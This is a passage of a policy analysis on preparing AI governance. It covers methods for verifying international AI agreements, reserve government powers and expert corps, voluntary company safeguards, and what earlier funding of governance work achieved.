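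Preparation may also fail to prevent bad rules. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because politicians who wanted to punish Germany ignored expert advice. After 2008, richer countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer ones had to accept them. Bad rules can also be hard to remove, because regulation tends to outlast the reasons for it. Good rules may not last, and Leicht gives the nuclear deal with Iran as an example.

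The best reply to these objections is that crises often produce rules whether or not anyone has prepared. Experts can't make leaders listen, but leaders who want advice at short notice can only take what is available. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad emergency rule, though it would also make a good one more likely to lapse.

### Methods of checking

Verification research can be useful without a crisis. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things governments might want to check, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a company applied and the uses of the finished system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND research institute, describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for months. The table adds inspections of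 data centres, which other researchers have studied.

| Method | Usable now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Mostly | Evidence that they would catch a determined government |
| Interviews with staff | Mostly | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Yes | Findings that other countries can check |
| Inspectors in data centres | Yes, if governments admit them | Continuous coverage |
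| Taps on the links between chips | No | Devices both sides trust, and ways to analyse the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | No | Tamper-proof equipment and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Security features in chips | Only in basic versions | Secure designs, and perhaps replacement chips |

Inspectors could start almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but labour-intensive. It cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

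The verification methods that are ready tend to be intrusive, and intrusive inspections delayed the test ban and the chemical weapons treaty. The methods that need the most research are taps and on-chip features meant to prove compliance without revealing a company's models or data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a step towards this, a way to record everything that passes between a cluster of chips and the outside world. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an AI agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can verify it, and Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about arms control.

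Much of the remaining work is engineering. Baker and colleagues call for trusted computing clusters, pilot projects and teams paid to break each method. They suggest funding from national AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Chips may need redesigning and replacing, which would probably take years.

The American government has a reason to want some of this work even if nobody ever negotiates a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways for BIS, exporters or accredited auditors to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The methods it considers could be in place in about a year. They might transfer imperfectly to a treaty, though, because a treaty would also have to cover American data centres, and Chinese officials may distrust tools developed to enforce export controls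 against them.

Domestic demand for governance work may also appear. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed independent organisations to assess large developers every six months. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), many such bills note that there are no accepted standards for assessing AI tools or verifiers, and researchers could help write them. Also in July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, responded with a report recommending that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

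Verification research also carries risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such research could show people how to evade restrictions and that others could use the tools to do harm. Baker and colleagues worry that a system able to watch all large AI projects would concentrate power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Officials and powers in reserve

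In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a strategy that does not need a treaty. Governments would avoid strict regulation for now, but would collect information, hire experts and prepare flexible powers to use if a danger becomes clear. Winter and Bullock argue that a government that waits for proof will start too late, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

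Many of their proposals would burden companies very little. They say the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want to protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and to create a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

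For powers, they suggest rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows why an agency should be able to update definitions. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold.

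Governments would have to pay for most of this. Britain promised its AI institute £100 million over two years, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Winter and Bullock say the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about a tenth as much. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify the cost. This argument supports larger budgets, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between grants, since applicants could claim a 5% chance for many projects.

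Trained officials and better information have support even from opponents of a treaty banning frontier AI development, such as Winter and Bullock, who call the treaty a bad idea. That support makes governments more likely to use them. They could also help with diplomacy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint on the US–China dialogue than mistrust, because neither government has a mature system for handling advanced AI as a security matter.

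Existing agencies can train staff and test models much sooner than they can obtain new legal powers, which a legislature has to grant. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If AI advances quickly, trained staff and model testing may be in place before any new powers are.

Winter and Bullock accept that a government with new tools may look for reasons to use them. They rely on oversight by elected politicians and deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, want emergency powers, including temporary restrictions on AI operations, that take effect automatically under set conditions, with courts and transparency rules to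 prevent abuse. Automatic powers would save the most time in a sudden crisis, but an untrustworthy government could do the most harm with them.

### Company rules

Companies can change their own rules without waiting for a legislature. A developer could decide this month to build in a kill switch that pauses a system, or a circuit breaker that stops a model from producing dangerous output. Because companies must adopt and pay for these measures themselves, a funder can contribute only research, outside testing or pressure.

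These rules are also easy to drop. Baker and colleagues note that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety and have rushed out products. Winter and Bullock point out that a group of companies can agree on excellent standards but has no legal power over a member that breaks them. Without a treaty, company rules are most valuable if AI arrives within a year or two, because they may be the only rules in place.

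### What earlier funding achieved

Since 2023, legislators have drawn on several kinds of earlier work, though it is hard to say how much donors contributed. The strongest link is between company safety documents and state law. According to Winter and Bullock, SB 53 and the RAISE Act essentially require developers to publish documents like those they were already writing voluntarily. Those documents gave legislators a modest, tested practice to require, but companies wrote them and may have done so without outside funding.

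Licensed independent verifiers have a similar history. *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposed private regulators supervised by government, and bills in Ohio and Congress now contain a version of the idea. Fathom, which campaigns for such verifiers, says some states have enacted laws that name them.

GovAI, a research organisation that trains people for careers in AI governance, said in its annual report for 2024 that its alumni had taken jobs in governments, AI companies and civil society groups. This is GovAI's own account, and some alumni would surely have found such jobs anyway.

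Unofficial diplomacy came before official diplomacy. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the centre's work with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, to October 2019. Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI in May 2026. The earlier contact may have made that easier, but the order of events does not show that it did.

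Public alarm could also explain all of this. The European Parliament added its rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, and American legislators were responding to the same events. Public attention probably determined when they acted, while earlier research supplied some of the content, much as the IAEA's guidelines did after Chernobyl. Separating the two effects would require comparing places where donors had paid for such work with similar places where they had not.

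Draft treaties have had less visible effect, since none seems to have led to negotiations. According to the 2023 proposal for a global compute cap, few people at the time had tried to write concrete treaty texts. The main change so far is that governments now have several drafts to choose from.
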